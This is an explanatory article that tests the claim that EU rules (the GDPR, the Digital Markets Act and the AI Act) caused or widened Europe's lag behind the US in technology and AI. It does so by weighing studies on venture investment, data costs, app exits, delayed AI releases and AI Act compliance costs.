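# "The EU regulates, the US innovates": does regulation deepen Europe's technology gap?

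## What does the claim say, and how far behind is Europe?

People who use the slogan "The EU regulates, the US innovates" mean that the European Union writes rules for digital technology while American companies build it. They usually also mean that the rules are one reason Europe has so few large technology firms. They mostly blame three EU laws: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the AI Act.

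A common longer version adds China: "America innovates, China replicates, Europe regulates." The earliest printed use that is easy to trace is a February 2024 column that a blog reposted as Thingfinder's *America innovates, China replicates* (2024). The columnist quoted the line as a saying, so it must be older. In June 2024 a business column, The Irish Times' *EU regulation may lock region in AI dark ages*, attributed a near-identical version to the technology industry, and added that the industry's warnings about regulation are "probably less impartial than they might like to think". A writer in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, IMF (2025), attributed the saying to critics of Europe. Bertelsmann Foundation's *From Idea to Impact* dismisses the short form as an "old trope" and argues that Europeans and Americans both innovate, but in ways shaped by their different ideas of rights.

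The most prominent proponent is JD Vance, the US vice president. At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, he told heads of state that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and singled out EU laws including the AI Act, according to Nover's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). He argued that overregulation "deters innovators from taking the risks necessary to advance the ball", as quoted in *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI* by VOA, a US government broadcaster. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has made similar arguments for longer. In June 2026 the FII Institute, a Saudi foundation that runs investment conferences, applied the argument to the AI Act. Its *Innovation Not Regulation* (2026) warns against regulating innovation before it has had a chance to flourish.

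These proponents make different claims. Some hold that regulation caused the technology gap. CSIS's *Who's Leaving Whom in the Dust*, from another Washington think tank, comes close to this, saying that Europe has the universities, the wealth and the entrepreneurs, "but tech regulation gets in the way". A weaker claim is that regulation widens a gap that has other causes. ITIF's *Europe's Innovation Lethargy Should Be a Lesson of What Not to Do* (2025) is nearer to this view. It calls the reasons "multifaceted" and gives a key role to the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should restrict a new technology until someone has shown it to be safe. A third claim, that loosening the rules now would narrow the gap, matters most to legislators.

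Evidence for one of these need not support another. The GDPR has applied only since May 2018, when Google, Amazon and Facebook already dominated their markets, so no finding about it can explain why Europe produced no equivalent of them, though it could still show that the law made matters worse. A fall in investment after a law takes effect doesn't prove that repeal would bring the money back, since firms have already paid to comply and every other obstacle is still there. Tristan Marcelin, a researcher at the European Parliament, writes in *Simplifying EU digital laws for competitiveness* (2025) that simplifying these laws may not be enough to boost innovation. But loosening a rule might help somewhat even if the rule had little to do with creating the gap.

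### The size of the gap

Europe's lag is widest in the production of AI models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford HAI, uses a list of notable models that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand, choosing them for advances in performance, historical significance or citations. For 2025 the list has 50 models from the United States, 30 from China and two from Europe, of which one is French and one British, so the EU has only one. The numbers are so small that a second French model would have doubled the EU's total, and the list doesn't cover every model. The index also assigns a model to a country if at least one author works at an institution there, so some models count twice. Its separate tally by organisation counts work from London-based DeepMind as Google's.

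American and Chinese companies compete for the top of the field. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model led by just 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). At the end of 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the strongest models with downloadable weights come from China. Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, is the best-known European developer of large language models, but it leads in neither group.

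Private investment in AI follows the same pattern. In 2025 it was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to AI Index figures reported by The Next Web (2026). Comparisons with the EU as a whole have to rely on older figures, many of which appear in the European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness* (2024). It is generally known as the Draghi report, after Mario Draghi, the former European Central Bank president and former Italian prime minister who delivered it in September 2024.

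| What is measured | United States | China | Europe | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 2 (EU: 1) | Stanford HAI |
| Venture capital invested in AI, 2023 | $68bn | $15bn | $8bn (EU) | Draghi report |
| Share of global venture capital funds raised | 52% | 40% | 5% (EU) | Draghi report |
| Share of research spending by leading software and internet firms | 71% | 15% | 7% (EU) | Draghi report |

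Venture capital is money that investors put into young firms in return for a share of ownership. It is only one part of private investment, so the 2023 and 2025 figures do not form a single series.

Europe lagged in technology firms before it lagged in AI. Draghi found that only four of the world's top 50 technology companies are European. No EU company worth over €100 billion was started from scratch in the last fifty years, while all six American companies worth over €1 trillion were. According to the IMF, productivity has risen by nearly 40% since 2005 in US technology firms and stagnated in European ones. But Draghi calculates that, excluding the technology sector, EU productivity grew about as fast as American productivity over the past twenty years.

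Companies can use AI without producing it, as when a German manufacturer runs its plant on an American model. This distinction matters for the argument about rules because a law can burden developers, users or both. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, finds the EU behind the United States in both investment and uptake. About 11% of EU companies used AI when Draghi wrote, against an EU target of 75% for 2030. In 2023 the share was 30% among large businesses and 7% among small and medium-sized ones. Europe also has strengths that don't show up in a count of models. Draghi puts its share of worldwide activity at around 22% in autonomous robotics and 17% in AI services.

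### What the three laws require

The GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016, covers organisations in the EU that handle personal data, and foreign ones that sell to people there or monitor their behaviour. An organisation needs a legal ground, such as consent, for each use of the data. It may collect only what a stated purpose requires, and it must let people see, correct and in many cases delete what it holds about them. National authorities enforce the law and can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €20 million if that is more.

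The DMA applies to very few companies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates the largest online platforms as gatekeepers, mainly by their market value or turnover and their number of users. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above rivals' or combine personal data from separate services without consent, and it must let users install apps from outside its own store. These rules are *ex ante*, meaning that they prescribe conduct in advance, whereas ordinary competition law penalises a firm after an authority has proved an abuse. Draghi counted only one gatekeeper based in the EU. The direct costs therefore fall almost entirely on foreign firms, and anyone who argues that the DMA harms European innovation has to show that it does so indirectly, for instance because gatekeepers withhold products from Europe.

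The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, and it binds any provider in the world whose systems or models reach users in the EU, as Nagrath explains in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (2026). It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and imposes few duties on most others. The heaviest duties, including risk management, documentation and human oversight, apply to high-risk systems, which are those used in listed sensitive fields such as hiring or credit and those inside certain regulated products. The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. Under separate rules, developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to guidelines from the European Commission (2025). If training a model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary steps of computer arithmetic), the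 law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and its developer must also test it for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

### The Draghi report and the slogan

Critics of EU regulation cite the Draghi report more than any other document. Draghi counts around 100 EU laws focused on technology and over 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. He complains that many of the laws dictate business practices in advance to avert risks that may never arise. His example is the AI Act's computing threshold, which some state-of-the-art models already exceeded in 2024. This is weak evidence for his complaint, because a threshold for the most advanced models should catch them. The complaint becomes stronger as training runs grow and ordinary models exceed the threshold too. The news service MLex reported that by 2026 experts and EU governments were urging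 an update, and the Commission had not committed to one.

Draghi was harsher in his spoken remarks than in his report. ANSA's *AI opens window of opportunities for EU* (2024) quotes him as saying of the GDPR and the AI Act, "We are killing our companies", and in 2025 he called for a pause to part of the AI Act. In the report, he calls the ambitions of both laws "commendable" but objects to their complexity, their overlaps and the different ways in which member states apply the GDPR. He sees an "unavoidable trade-off" between stronger safeguards in advance and lighter rules that favour investment, but he wants simpler rules "without lowering consumer standards". He says it is too early to judge the effects of the DMA, and he asks for faster enforcement.

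Regulation is also only one part of Draghi's diagnosis. He sees a static industrial structure as the root of Europe's weakness in digital technology. Car makers have led European research spending for two decades, while in the United States the lead passed from cars and pharmaceuticals to software and then to digital firms. He names three weak points for AI, cloud computing and quantum computing.

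- Capital is short, partly because Europe has few large pension funds to invest in young companies.
- So are skills. The EU has 203 graduates in information and communication technology per million inhabitants, the United States 335, and many of the best leave for higher pay.
- The market is fragmented, with rules that differ from one member state to the next.

Electricity prices two to three times those in the United States also hold Europe back. Draghi suspects that venture capital is scarce partly because start-ups that cannot easily expand across the EU's 27 countries have less use for it. Of the 147 European start-ups founded between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, most of them to the United States.

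Fragmentation is partly a regulatory problem, but not the one the slogan describes. A company that faces 27 versions of a rule may benefit more from a single EU rule that every authority applies in the same way than from repeal. Much of what Draghi recommends is also unrelated to deregulation. He wants to double the EU's research budget to €200 billion over seven years, expand public computing capacity and issue common debt for joint investment. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, offers a rival explanation of the gap based on similar factors.

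Summaries of Draghi's report left out most of this. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Boosting EU Competitiveness*, published on a technology-industry blog, presents the report chiefly as a plea to cut red tape. The think tank CEPA wrote of a "regulatory tech tsunami" and compared more than 13,000 pieces of EU legislation over five years with 5,500 American federal laws. In the report, the American figure consists of about 3,500 laws and 2,000 resolutions, and Draghi warns that the two legal systems are hard to compare. The comparison also leaves out US state laws, and the 13,000 EU acts cover every subject, including fisheries.

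### How rules could slow innovation

The simplest mechanism is that compliance takes money and staff away from development. An engineer who has to document a training set, for example, has less time to improve the model. Draghi adds that, for AI in particular, limits on storing and processing data make it harder to assemble the large data sets that training requires. The loss is smaller when the compliance work would have been worth doing anyway, as some security and quality checks would.

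Rules can also slow trial and error. Many successful products were unplanned at first, and a firm that must describe and justify each use in advance will try fewer of them. Even regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision, may lead innovators to abandon promising ideas early, according to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2025). The same commentary also describes the harms of the permissive American approach, mainly through the example of the subprime mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. Slower experimentation means fewer bad products as well as fewer good ones, so a count of inventions alone leaves out the harm avoided.

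Compliance weighs more heavily on small firms because much of its cost is fixed: a legal review that costs €200,000 takes a fifth of the revenue of a company with sales of €1 million, but 0.02% of the revenue of one with sales of €1 billion. Draghi concludes that only larger companies, often from outside the EU, can afford to comply. If so, European rules protect American incumbents from European challengers. Nagrath, writing for ITIF, argues that the AI Act disproportionately burdens American firms because they supply most of the models. Both can be right, since the largest firms may pay the most in total and the least in proportion to their size. But the two complaints imply different effects on Europe's lag in AI models, because a law that mainly handicapped American developers would, other things being equal, narrow it.

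The last mechanism is uncertainty. When a company does not know whether a product will be lawful, and could not recover its investment if it wasn't, waiting for guidance is often sensible, even if the rule later proves mild. The Irish Times gave regulatory uncertainty as the main reason Apple held back its new AI features from Europe in 2024. Uncertainty also complicates the case for loosening the rules, because each amendment makes companies unsure again what the law will be. Raising the AI Act's computing threshold, for example, would spare the developers of ordinary models some duties, but it would also change a rule that other companies have already planned around.

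## Have Europe's data protection and platform laws slowed investment and AI products?

The GDPR has the longest record of the three laws, and most economists who study it use *difference-in-differences*. This method compares the change in a group that the law covers with the change in a similar group that it doesn't cover, to try to separate the law's effect from everything else that changed in 2018. Suppose investors financed 100 European start-ups a month before the law and 90 afterwards, while the American figure rose from 200 to 220. Europe fell to 90% of its old level and the United States rose to 110%, so European deals fell by 18% relative to American ones (0.9 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 0.82). The method isolates the law's effect only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the law. Its results are also relative. In this example, the number of European deals fell by 10%, not 18%.

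### Venture capital

In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) used 97,717 venture deals from 2014 to 2019 to compare 24 European countries, including the United Kingdom, with the American states. After the GDPR took effect, the number of European deals led by US investors fell by 21% and their value by 13%, relative to American deals led by European investors.

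European investors also cut back at home, but by less, with falls of 13% in number and 4.5% in value. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary by the NBER, which issued the paper, describes neither fall as statistically significant. The paper's results table marks both as significant at the 10% level, the loosest economists normally use, so there is weak evidence of a fall.

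If the GDPR caused the fall in US-led deals, start-ups that depend on data should have suffered most, and they did. Their US-led deals fell by about 25%, compared with about 15% for other start-ups. The fall among the others means that either the law put investors off far beyond the data business or part of the fall had another cause. A revised version of the paper, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), addresses this by also subtracting the change in industries that rely less on data. After that adjustment, financing rounds with American but no European investors still fell by 19.2% in relative terms in Europe's data-heavy industries, which strengthens the case against the GDPR.

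Comparisons with American deals may overstate Europe's loss, because American investors did more deals at home over the same period and some of that money might otherwise have gone to Europe. The effect also shrank, from as much as 26% in the first ten months to about 15% by the end of 2019, when the data stop. Two of the four original authors acknowledge support from the Data Catalyst Institute, an industry-linked research group.

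Jia and colleagues estimate the loss of investment from deals with American participation at about $1.6 billion a year. They take 10% of the average monthly investment in such deals, which is $55 million per country, and multiply by 24 countries and 12 months. The 10% figure is imprecise, and its standard error implies a 95% confidence range for the annual loss of roughly zero to $3 billion.

Even the top of that range, $1.6 billion, is small compared with the gap in venture capital. Over the past decade, annual venture investment averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States. Assuming an EU GDP of about $15 trillion, Europe would need another $75 billion a year to match the American rate, so the loss is about 2% of the gap. The GDP assumption is consistent with the study's data, in which European start-ups receive about $30 billion a year, or 0.2% of $15 trillion. Adding the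 fall in deals with only European investors, calculated in the same way, brings the loss to about $2.4 billion, or 3% of the gap.

ITIF's *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025) estimates a larger fall, of 26% relative to the United States. If the GDPR caused all of it, the loss would be about $10 billion a year on the same assumptions, about a seventh of the gap. ITIF also cites a cumulative gap of $1.21 trillion between 2015 and 2024, but that figure is the whole difference between the two markets and starts three years before the GDPR applied.

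This calculation leaves out indirect losses. A start-up that never finds its first investor cannot raise hundreds of millions later, and American investors bring contacts and advice as well as money. But these indirect losses would have to be more than twenty times the direct loss to explain even half of the gap. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the GDPR widened the venture capital gap, at least for a time, but there is almost no evidence that it caused the gap.

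### The cost of data

In *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), a speech he gave a year after his report, Draghi said that the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 20% for European firms compared with American ones. He attributed the figure to "research" without naming any. His source is very probably *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024), because its original findings match both the figure and the comparison. A February 2026 revision of the paper raised the estimate to 22.4%.

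The economists used a large cloud-computing provider's records of how much data tens of thousands of firms stored, and how much computing they did, between 2015 and 2021. Two years after the GDPR took effect, European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms and used 15% less computing. The economists inferred the 20% rise in the cost of data from these changes rather than observing it in firms' bills. They calculated how much the cost must have risen for a cost-minimising firm to cut storage that far relative to computing. The estimate covers everything that makes data more costly to hold, including security, record-keeping and the risk of fines.

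Production costs rose far less, partly because data account for only 23% of what firms spend on data and computing together. A 22.4% rise in the cost of data would therefore raise the combined cost by about 5%. Demirer and colleagues, calculating firm by firm, find 3.9%. Data and computing are also a small expense compared with wages, equipment and materials, so total variable costs rose by only 0.62% in software, 0.16% in other services and 0.08% in manufacturing. Firms need data and computing together, so they could not avoid the increase by replacing data with computing, but they spend too little on data for this to have raised their total costs much.

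These small percentages still add up to €18.1 billion a year across the industries studied. That figure excludes fixed costs, any loss of innovation, all multinational companies and the benefits of privacy. The cost of data also rose less for larger firms, which supports Draghi's view that compliance favours larger companies.

Draghi cited the 20% figure to support a different complaint, that legal uncertainty makes it hard to train AI models on public web data. The study covers ordinary firms' use of cloud storage in the years before ChatGPT. A company that trains language models depends far more on data than a typical manufacturer does, so the GDPR may well cost it more than 0.62%, but this study cannot show how much more.

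### Apps, websites and new products

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. When the GDPR took effect, more than a third of the available apps disappeared, and the rate at which new ones arrived fell by 47.2%. The missing apps were not all trivial. Developers rarely know in advance which apps will succeed, and the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of launches. Using a model of the market, the economists estimate that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the benefit to consumers by 32%.

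They had no control group, however, because the law's reach beyond Europe makes unaffected apps hard to find. In a reply, researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Google was then removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store on a larger scale than ever before. The number of apps there began to fall in late March 2018, almost two months before the law applied, and more than 116,000 disappeared in one day. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store shrank only from 2.03 million to 1.96 million apps over the summer, in line with its earlier trend.

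Janßen and colleagues had considered changes in Google's policies and judged that the timing did not fit, but the Oxford researchers argue that they missed this change. The comparison with Apple makes it hard to believe that the GDPR removed a third of all apps, though it probably removed some. In Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. Even a reliable count of the apps lost would be weak evidence about Europe's lag, since American developers with European users faced the same rules.

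The evidence on whether the GDPR helped large American companies is better. For *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) visited more than 27,000 websites repeatedly during 2018, appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which outside suppliers each site used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites cut their use of suppliers by 15%. They tended to keep the biggest ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share.

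Both effects had mostly disappeared by the end of 2018, although concentration among advertising suppliers was still 6.3% higher than before. Johnson and colleagues are more confident in the immediate changes than in the recovery, because websites had been adding suppliers for years and might have added more without the law. Enforcement was also weak. Regulators imposed no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites had little reason to keep up costly precautions. The study supports the argument that European rules can protect American incumbents, but it found that the protection lasted only months for most kinds of supplier.

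*The Impact of the EU General Data Protection Regulation on Product Innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2023) found that the law also substantially shifted firms in Germany from radical innovation, meaning entirely new products, to incremental improvements of existing ones. The study applied difference-in-differences to Germany's regular survey of innovation in firms. Blind, Niebel and Rammer argue that the GDPR made firms reorganise their data, which helped them find ways to improve existing products, while compliance took up resources they needed for new ones.

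An earlier version, *The Impact of the EU General Data Protection Regulation on Innovation* (Rammer, Blind and Niebel, 2022), found that the law increased innovation activity overall. The shift towards improvements appeared both in firms that said the GDPR had complicated their innovation and in the much smaller group that said it had helped. In *How Stricter Data Protection Regulations Impact Innovation in Firms*, the German research institute ZEW reported that 40% of firms in Germany said the law had affected their innovation.

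This study covers only German firms, so it cannot measure how far Germany fell behind the United States. But Draghi's main worry is that Europe produces too few radically new technologies. If the GDPR shifted firms from inventing new technologies to improving existing ones, it worsened that weakness, even if total innovation rose.

### AI products that came late or not at all

Since 2023, European users have often had to wait for American AI products. CEPA gives several examples. Google postponed its chatbot Bard after Ireland's Data Protection Commission raised concerns. Meta stopped plans to train its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts when the same regulator objected. It then withheld a model that could process images and video, citing the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". OpenAI's video generator Sora was also missing at first from both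 the EU and the United Kingdom, according to a commentary in Fortune (2025). Neither the DMA nor the AI Act applies in the United Kingdom, so those two laws cannot fully explain Sora's absence.

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, measured how common such delays are. Its *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. For 11% of these releases, the companies launched later in the EU than in the United States or withheld the release from the EU. The share was 7% in the United Kingdom. Meta delayed or withheld releases in the EU most often, at about 26% of its total.

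GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases across the two markets mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law. Nine had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. GovAI found no strong evidence that laws other than data protection law, including the AI Act, had caused delays. Figueiredo notes in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (2026) that this could change with enforcement of the AI Act, which had not begun for general-purpose models when the data ended.

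Most delays did not keep Europeans from the best model available. The exception was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which reached the EU as a web app 71 days late while it was the highest-ranked model in the world. But Anthropic opened its programming interface to developers in both the EU and the United States on the first day, and the interface matters more than the app to a European start-up that makes AI products.

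The British rate is lower even though the United Kingdom kept a data protection law broadly similar to the GDPR after leaving the EU. GovAI attributes the difference to milder enforcement and to regulators who clarified sooner how the law applies to language models. If that is right, the EU could avoid some delays by issuing guidance faster, without changing the law.

Delays have also become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market. They limited some models to selected organisations, and US export controls later forced Anthropic to temporarily withdraw two of its most advanced models. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be the greater obstacle to European access.

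GovAI inferred the causes from public sources, including the companies' own explanations, and a company that wants looser rules has a reason to blame the existing ones. The study also measures access to American models, whereas Europe's lag in AI models lies in how few it makes. Late access can hurt European firms that would have used a model in their own products or research, but it also gives a European competitor such as Mistral some time without its strongest rivals. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, says in Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that policymakers should treat delays as one factor when they design rules for AI.

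### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

In 2024 Apple withheld Apple Intelligence, its new set of AI features, from Europe, citing "regulatory uncertainties brought about by the Digital Markets Act". This is the best-known delay that a company has blamed on the DMA, but GovAI's data do not include it because they do not cover Apple. The DMA requires Apple to let users choose other companies' AI services and to make its own features work with competing devices. Apple argued that this would endanger users' privacy and security, and asked the European Commission how much access it had to give.

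Many European policymakers suspected that Apple and other American companies were holding products back to make a political point, according to CEPA. A company that opposes a law benefits when customers blame that law for a missing product. Apple offered the features to European Mac users first and planned to release them on iPhones there in April 2025. The DMA covers Apple's phone and tablet software but not its Mac software, so this pattern fits Apple's explanation, but it would also fit a deliberate attempt to make the DMA unpopular. Věra Jourová, then an EU commissioner, accepted that making sure products do people good might mean they arrive "one, two months, half a year later than somewhere else".

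Getting an American product some months late hurts European consumers, but it doesn't by itself make European companies less inventive. Defenders of the DMA argue that the law should help those companies by opening markets that the mostly American gatekeepers control. For example, Apple's duty to admit other AI services gives a European developer a way to reach iPhone users that Apple could otherwise close.

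The DMA's main duties have applied only since March 2024, so economists have far less evidence on it than on the GDPR. In *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, Meyers and de Streel (2026) draw on research about regulation in general to argue that rules can increase innovation when dominant firms are suppressing competition, but that poorly designed rules can protect those firms. They advise scepticism when large incumbents want a rule removed and smaller, younger firms want to keep it. This advice does little to serve the interests of Amazon, Booking.com and Microsoft, which are all gatekeepers under the DMA and supported or contributed to the project.

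By that test, complaints about the GDPR deserve more weight than complaints about the DMA. More than 50 companies, including Ericsson, Klarna and Spotify, signed an open letter that Meta organised in 2024 asking for clearer rules on the use of European data. Spotify has complained to the Commission about Apple's control of its app store, so it is not generally an ally of the gatekeepers.

However, Meyers and de Streel add that regulation stimulates innovation only where firms have a realistic way to develop an alternative. Lawmakers hoped that the GDPR would create a thriving European privacy technology industry, but it did not. Similarly, requiring iPhones to accept rival assistants helps Mistral only if enough people prefer its assistant. Otherwise, OpenAI and Google are most likely to benefit.

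## Has the AI Act held back European AI, and why was part of it postponed?

The AI Act is much newer than the GDPR, and its heaviest duties do not apply yet. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, but it takes effect in stages. Its bans have applied since February 2025. The duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although the Commission could not fine those developers until August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems, which account for most of the expected cost, were due to start in August 2026 but have been postponed to December 2027 at the earliest.

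Any effect so far must therefore come mainly from companies anticipating the law, for example by dropping a product they expect to become costly, or from uncertainty about what it will require. These effects could have begun as early as 2021, but they cannot have created Europe's lag in AI investment, which was already wide that year. The United States received 53% of global investment in AI start-ups in 2021, China 23% and the EU 6%, according to OECD figures in Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022).

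### Estimates of the cost

The most widely quoted estimate of the AI Act's cost is 17%, which DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* presented as a share of total AI investment. The figure comes from a study for the Commission by a Brussels think tank and two consultancies. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, then calculated that the law would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years.

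CEPS, the think tank behind the original study, called this a gross exaggeration in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). The 17% applies only to high-risk systems, and only if the company meets none of the law's requirements in its ordinary business. CEPS assumed that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, which reduces the €31 billion to about €3 billion. Companies' existing good practice would reduce it further.

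The total depends heavily on how many systems count as high-risk. The Commission expected 5–15%. In Hub France IA's survey, 113 European start-ups classified their own main products, between 33% and 50% of them as high-risk. But a third of the start-ups had not studied the law before the survey, and all were judging a draft. The final law exempts systems that pose no significant risk, even in the fields it lists as high-risk.

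Specialists have since found shares between these two estimates. *AI Act* (2023), by appliedAI, a German AI organisation that also took part in the start-up survey, examined more than 100 systems in companies. It classed 18% as high-risk and could not determine whether another 40% were. *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023) applied the 2021 draft to a list of German AI products and found that the law would regulate only about 30% of them at all. After the law entered into force, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe with Bavarian government funding, classified 559 German AI start-ups by their riskiest use and found 25% to be high-risk. That method counts a company as high-risk even if most of its systems are not.

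| Estimate | What it covers | High-risk share | Average added cost (17% × share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's assumption | All AI systems | 5–15% | 0.9–2.6% |
| Hub France IA | Start-ups' own judgement of their main product | 33–50% | 5.6–8.5% |
| appliedAI | Systems in companies | 18–58% | 3.1–9.9% |
| appliedAI Institute for Europe | German start-ups, by riskiest use | 25% | 4.3% |

The last column shows the cost as a share of all AI spending, assuming that no company already complies, so it is closer to a maximum than a forecast. Even a cost of 10% would be small compared with the more than eightfold difference in AI venture capital between the United States and the EU.

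Average costs are a poor guide for a start-up whose only product is high-risk. The law requires such a company to have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for design, testing and correction. CEPS estimated that a new one costs €193,000–330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left this cost out of their assessment because they assumed that most companies making AI systems already have a quality management system. That is reasonable for a maker of medical devices, but not for a new software company. One French start-up in the 2022 survey could not estimate its costs because it had four employees and nobody in charge of quality. The original law let firms with fewer than ten employees meet this duty in a simplified way, and the 2026 amendment extends that option to all small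 and medium-sized companies. The early estimates therefore probably overstate what most start-ups will pay.

### What firms and economists expected

Hub France IA and AI organisations from five other countries surveyed start-ups and venture capital firms in autumn 2022. About 51% of the start-ups expected the AI Act to slow their AI development. The survey's summary says 16% were considering leaving the EU or giving up AI, but the detailed results put that share at about 12% and give 16% as the share that expected the law to help them. Of the 15 venture capital firms, 73% expected European AI start-ups to become less competitive, although only 60% of these investors had looked at the law beforehand.

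These answers are weak evidence of what the law would do. The survey's organisers were campaigning for changes to the draft, and a founder who wants lighter rules loses nothing by saying that the company might move abroad. Nobody has checked how many of the companies moved.

The App Association, an American trade group for small software developers, later commissioned the polling firm TechnoMetrica to ask more than 1,000 small technology firms about delays that had already happened. Jones (2025), in *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, reported that October that nearly 60% of European developers said regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44% of American ones.

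The American figure is high for a country with no comparable federal AI law, so firms evidently report many delays that the AI Act did not cause. The European group also includes British firms, and the survey did not separate the AI Act from the GDPR and the DMA. The AI Act explains at most part of the 14-point difference.

The App Association also estimates that delays cost each European firm between $109,000 and $375,000 a year. Most of that is money firms would have saved by using AI, but the calculation of these savings contains a serious error. It multiplies a typical firm's entire operating costs by the share of firms that save money with AI (85%) and by several other factors, but not by how much those firms save, a median of 8.9% in the same survey. Including that factor reduces the savings lost in a year-long delay from $313,000 to about $28,000.

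Apple provided more than half of the association's sponsorship revenue in 2020, according to Gizmodo's *Apple’s Quietly Funding an ‘Astroturf Lobbying Group’ Claiming to Represent App Developers*. Four former employees said Apple also shapes the association's policy positions, The Star's *Apple flexes muscle as quiet power behind app developer group* (2022) reported. Apple opposes the DMA, so it has an interest in the result.

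CCIA, a trade group for large technology companies, helped launch a similar survey of 155 European founders. ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts* reports that 45% had paused or cancelled features and 58% had delayed entering another EU market. The 58% figure suggests that differences between member states trouble founders at least as much as the content of any one EU law.

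Economists have less at stake. In 2024 the Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school asked a panel of leading economists, most of them at European universities, whether the AI Act would put European technology firms at a substantial disadvantage. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, thought the complexity of compliance might lead some entrepreneurs to leave the EU. Patrick Honohan, a former governor of Ireland's central bank, doubted that the Act was what would hold European firms back.

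Jan Pieter Krahnen of Goethe University Frankfurt argued that the AI Act does not put European developers at a distinct disadvantage, because it binds everyone who sells in Europe. That is true of competition within Europe. But an American start-up can grow at home before it has to deal with European rules, while a European one usually has to do so from its first customer.

### What researchers have measured

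Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, tested whether healthcare AI in Europe changed after the Commission announced the law. They followed approvals of AI-enabled medical devices, patent filings and venture capital for healthcare AI companies over six years. They used an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before an event and checks whether later figures show a sudden jump or a new slope.

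They found no sustained, statistically significant change. The one exception was in OECD data, where averages differed between EU and non-EU countries, but this does not show that the law caused the difference.

Six years of data could easily be too little to show a modest effect. Healthcare is also unusual because medical devices already needed approval before sale, so the AI Act adds less work for their makers than for makers of hiring software, for example. But stricter EU rules for medical devices took effect in May 2021, a month after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Those rules should have reduced approvals, so the lack of any fall is a little more reassuring.

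*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) uses the synthetic control method to study AI patents. It compares the EU with a "synthetic EU", a combination of countries outside the bloc that had followed the same path before the AI Act was proposed in 2021. The United States made up half of the combination, and the United Kingdom, South Korea and Switzerland made up the rest. After the proposal, the real EU did slightly better than the synthetic one.

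To test whether chance could explain the difference, the study repeated the analysis with each of the 11 available comparison countries in the EU's place. The EU's result ranked seventh of the twelve, so chance could easily explain it. The study also had only one year of data after the proposal, and most patents filed that soon come from research that began before it. It therefore provides almost no evidence about the AI Act's effect in either direction.

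GovAI also found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed American models. So nobody has yet measured any harm from the Act, but these studies could only have detected a large, early effect. The critics' strongest evidence is still how much companies expect the Act to cost them.

### The campaign for a pause

On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mercedes-Benz, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. The pause would cover both the high-risk duties and the duties for general-purpose models, which were due to start a month later. The chief executive of Mistral, a young company with much larger American rivals, also signed, which suggests the letter was not only a defence of established companies.

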